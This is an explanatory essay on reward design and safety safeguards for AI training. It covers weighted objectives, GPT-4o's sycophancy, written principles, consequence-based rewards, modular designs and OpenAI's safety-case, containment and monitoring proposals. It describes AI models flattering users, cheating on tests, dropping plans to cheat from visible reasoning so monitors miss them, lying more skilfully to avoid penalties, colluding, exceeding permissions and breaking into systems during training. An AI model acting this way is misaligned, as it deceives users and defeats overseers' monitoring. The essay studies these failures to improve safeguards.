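A weighted sum that subtracts 3 points for each percentage point of deletions gives A a score of 81, B 78.5 and C 69.7, so A wins. A hard limit of 1 per cent on deletions excludes A, and B wins because it completes more jobs than C. If avoiding deletions takes strict priority, C wins. The measurements are the same in each case, so the winner depends on which rule the developer chooses.

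Priorities among criteria are easy to encode wrongly in a reward. In *EvoIdeator* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model writes research proposals, and a second model checks them against nine yes-or-no criteria. Five of these, such as feasibility and a sound method, are meant to take priority over the other four, such as good writing. A proposal that meets at least four of the main criteria earns one point for each main criterion it meets. Any other proposal earns one point for each of the nine it meets. Under the formula as printed, a proposal that meets everything earns 5, while one that misses two main criteria and meets all the others earns 7. Giving 5 points for each main criterion and 1 for each of the rest would fix this, because meeting all four minor criteria would earn less than meeting one main criterion.

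Training still helped. After a round of written feedback, 58 per cent of the trained model's proposals had a sound method, compared with 39 per cent for the original model. But the trained model's proposals met only about three of the five main criteria on average, so the priority rule probably applied to a minority of proposals.

### When one objective improves at another's expense

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine ways of combining objectives by training small language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine methods made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the same training procedure, only the plain weighted sum had this problem, although one method again failed to learn. Accuracy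 fell in all but one of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Whether accuracy falls therefore depends on both how a developer combines the objectives and which model they start with.

Lu and Jiang derive a rule for what a small training step does to each objective:

change in average rₘ ≈ η × Cov(rₘ, s)

Here rₘ is the score on objective m, s is the combined score and η is the step size. The covariance is positive if answers with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on objective m.

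Suppose a model writes a full solution half the time and an incorrect shortcut the other half. The full solution scores 1 for accuracy, 0 for brevity and 0.5 for clarity. The shortcut scores 0, 1 and 1. With equal weights, the totals are 1.5 and 2, so the covariance between accuracy and the total is −0.125, and training favours the shortcut. With η at 0.1, sixty steps would raise the shortcut's share from 50 to 95 per cent. If the developer doubled the weight on accuracy, the totals would be 2.5 and 2, and training would favour the full solution.

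The right weights can change during training because the covariance depends on the answers the model currently writes. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, final accuracy was 43.5 per cent with COVER, compared with 35.8 per cent with a plain weighted sum. Accuracy with COVER still ended about 10 points below its peak. The method also requires somebody to choose the targets.

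In GRPO training, a model learns little from an extra reward for something it almost never does, such as admitting uncertainty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, address this by adjusting the model's internal activity during training to make the behaviour more or less pronounced. They then reward correctness plus the strength of the adjustment. They report better control than with an ordinary extra reward, with accuracy maintained or improved. However, the bonus depends on the strength of the adjustment rather than on what the model wrote, so the method relies on the adjustment producing the intended behaviour.

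### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training already used several reward signals, which covered correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers, among other things. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

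For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a quarter of the main signal's weight, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.925 to 0.825. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model also did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began withdrawing it. The company had already changed the system prompt, the standing instructions in the model's context, which reduced much of the harm before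 it could restore the old weights.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't separate the thumbs signal's effect from those of the other changes. Still, the case shows that adding several signals together can fail in much the same way as using one. Keeping them separate wouldn't necessarily have exposed the problem either, since none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to let problems like this block a release even when the numbers look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also conceded that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

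### Writing the principles down

A developer can write down the standards for a good answer instead of having the model infer them from many examples of raters' comparisons. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using a list of principles, and the developer trains the reward model on its choices. OpenAI has also trained its o-series models to reason through written safety rules before they answer.

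A written rule can protect people who would be outvoted. In the college-admissions example, the rule "mention financial aid that a student might otherwise miss" would keep the Pell Grant in the answers even if 80 per cent of raters preferred to leave it out. The people who write the rules decide the trade-off, and others can read their decision and object to it. This is better than leaving the trade-off to a voting rule that the developer may not know they are using.

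But principles can conflict. Being honest about a beginner's short story may mean being less kind, so the document has to rank honesty and kindness or leave the choice to the model. Constitutional AI also applies the principles through a reward model, which the language model can over-optimise like any other.

A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The document gave OpenAI a standard to judge the model by, but it helped only once somebody checked the model against it.

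### Rewarding what actually happens

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton propose basing rewards on the consequences of an agent's actions. A rater who only reads a cake recipe has to guess how the cake will taste, which someone who eats the cake would know. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements, and feedback on the user's satisfaction would gradually correct it.

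Rewarding measured consequences would help most when raters can't judge an answer in advance. A convincing but faulty program would lose reward when it crashed, even if every rater had approved it. But the measurements are still proxies. Some drugs can lower a person's resting heart rate, as exercise can, so a lower rate doesn't always mean better fitness. Other consequences, such as those of pension advice, appear too late to be much use in training.

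Byrnes objected in 2025 that proposals of this kind don't solve the alignment problem. He points out that a reward function can penalise only the misconduct it detects. A penalty for lying is therefore a penalty for getting caught, and an agent can avoid it by lying more skilfully. User feedback has a similar weakness. It can correct the reward if dissatisfied users notice what is wrong and complain, but an agent that deceives or pressures them may never receive the complaint.

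Byrnes expects a powerful agent with the wrong reward function to be indifferent to whether people live or die. He wants to improve the reward rather than abandon it, and calls for a field of "reward function design" because reinforcement learning textbooks devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and hundreds of pages to maximising it. He suggests starting with the brain, whose innate rewards at least sometimes lead to compassion and respect for norms.

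He admits that nobody knows the right reward function and that there may not be one. His warning is mainly about future agents that learn much more through reinforcement than current language models do, which he considers much harder to align. Nobody has built such agents, so neither his prediction nor Silver and Sutton's remedy has been tested directly.

### Making misconduct expensive inside the system

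Reward is only one part of an agent's design. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, proposes changing the agent's internal structure so that misconduct leaves the responsible part worse off than good behaviour would. Chai compares RLHF to a city without property rights, where the police have to settle every dispute, and wants to build the equivalent of property rights and contracts into the machine.

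The proposed system has five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. They compete for computing resources, and each module's share depends on its performance. A matrix sets how strongly each module supports or restrains the others. For example, the rules module might restrain exploration with an initial strength of 0.3. If a module damages the work of others, an interference penalty reduces its share of resources in later rounds.

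Suppose the system could answer a question by inventing a plausible fact. The knowledge module detects that the invention contradicts its records and penalizes the adaptation module, which helped with the shortcut. The rules module penalizes the exploration module, which produced the false claim. The reasoning module, which could have worked out a true answer, signals that it needs more resources. If an honest answer takes 5 units of computing and an invented one takes 2, an interference penalty of 4 raises the invented answer's total to 6 and favors the honest answer, but a penalty of 2 raises it only to 4, which still favors the invention.

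The size of the costs is therefore crucial. In Chai's scheme, human designers choose the modules and the initial matrix, which sets the costs, and then watch for warning signs, such as the rules module losing nearly all its resources. Training also changes the matrix, so the costs can drift from what the designers chose. Chai wants each module's share to match its true contribution to the whole, which poses the same estimation problem as a difference reward.

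Chai reports no experiment showing that such a system behaves better and doesn't explain what would stop the modules from colluding, although the paper does warn that one module might gain resources without earning them. Modules could collude without any secret agreement. If users like an invented answer and every module is rewarded for their approval, the knowledge module may get more reward by not reporting the contradiction. A designer could reward it for reporting errors, but that would also encourage false alarms. Somebody would have to check the reports, which brings back the problem of raters who can't tell whether an answer is true.

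The system's internal penalties may also fail to reflect harm outside it. A fraudulent email could cheat its victim without contradicting any stored fact or disrupting any module's work. The system would be penalized for writing it only if the designers had given the rules module a suitable rule. Chai accepts that the framework doesn't determine which values to build in. The modules might also settle on bland answers that incur small penalties but help nobody. The paper therefore presents the design as a complement to RLHF under permanent human oversight.

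### Safeguards outside the reward

A developer can also assume that training will sometimes fail and try to limit the damage. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the idea comes from safety-critical industries.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because the company doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

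The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the proposal's three parts. Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for cheating by finding faulty tasks and penalising attempts to exploit the tests. Containment should keep a model inside an isolated environment even if it tries to leave. Monitoring should detect harmful actions, alert a person and pause the run if necessary. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers.

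Monitoring can take a lot of computing. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring system added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). There is some evidence that monitoring works. OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face attack through its newer monitors, as described in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into the company's systems. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already knew about, so the result doesn't show how well the monitors would detect a new kind of attack.

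#### Why graders shouldn't see the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's guidelines advise against letting automated graders see this reasoning, even though that would let the training reward penalise bad reasoning.

Suppose the coding assistant can write a correct invoice function a quarter of the time, but can always pass by cheating on the tests. An honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.25, and cheating earns 1. If the developer subtracts 2 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, open cheating earns −1, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. The penalty can therefore teach the assistant to leave the plan to cheat out of its reasoning, where the developer would have seen it.

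More detailed feedback usually helps with credit assignment, but feedback on a model's reasoning can make the model harder to supervise. OpenAI accidentally let graders see the reasoning in some of its training runs, and its investigation suggested that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor. It is still sensible to keep reasoning hidden from graders, because a model that had learned to hide its plans might be hard to recognise.

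#### What the layers depend on

Several safeguards are much better than one only if they fail in different situations. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1 per cent. But if both rely on the model's written reasoning, and the same 10 per cent of dangerous actions leave no trace in it, the second monitor adds nothing. This is a good reason to add containment, which doesn't rely on reading the model's reasoning.

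OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends the company's safeguards from training to deployment. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows less about how well aligned a model is, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. It concludes that frontier training should take place without live internet access. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor, and it wants the test for passing the first of its proposed capability limits to focus on this problem.

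Safeguards also need someone willing to act on them. In 2025, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. In 2026, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its permissions. The blogger thezvi welcomed that decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and thought the safety-case proposal would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, though perhaps still not enough.

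OpenAI's own committees review its decisions about risk. It has also given four outside organisations access to some internal resources so they can assess its safeguards. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that this access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

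### Which weaknesses remain

| Proposal | Who decides the trade-offs | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rewards or limits | Whoever sets the weights, limits or order | Objectives that a single score hides | Errors in every score, and interference between them |
| Written principles | The document's authors, and the model that interprets it | Standards that raters' choices leave unclear | Conflicts between principles, and gaps between rules and behaviour |
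| Rewards from consequences | Whoever chooses the measurements, and the user | Answers that people can't judge in advance | Misleading measurements and undetected misconduct |
| Competing modules | Whoever designs the modules and sets their costs | In theory, tracing misconduct to one part | Collusion, harm to outsiders and the lack of any test |
| Safeguards outside the reward | Company committees, with some outside review | Damage when training fails | The model's motives, and failures that every layer misses |

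A developer could combine several of these proposals, for example by training on measured consequences, setting a hard limit on unapproved deletions, and keeping the assistant in an isolated environment until it passed tests based on written principles. But the developer might still not know whether the assistant wants the code to work or only wants to look good, and in the second case isolation would just limit the damage.
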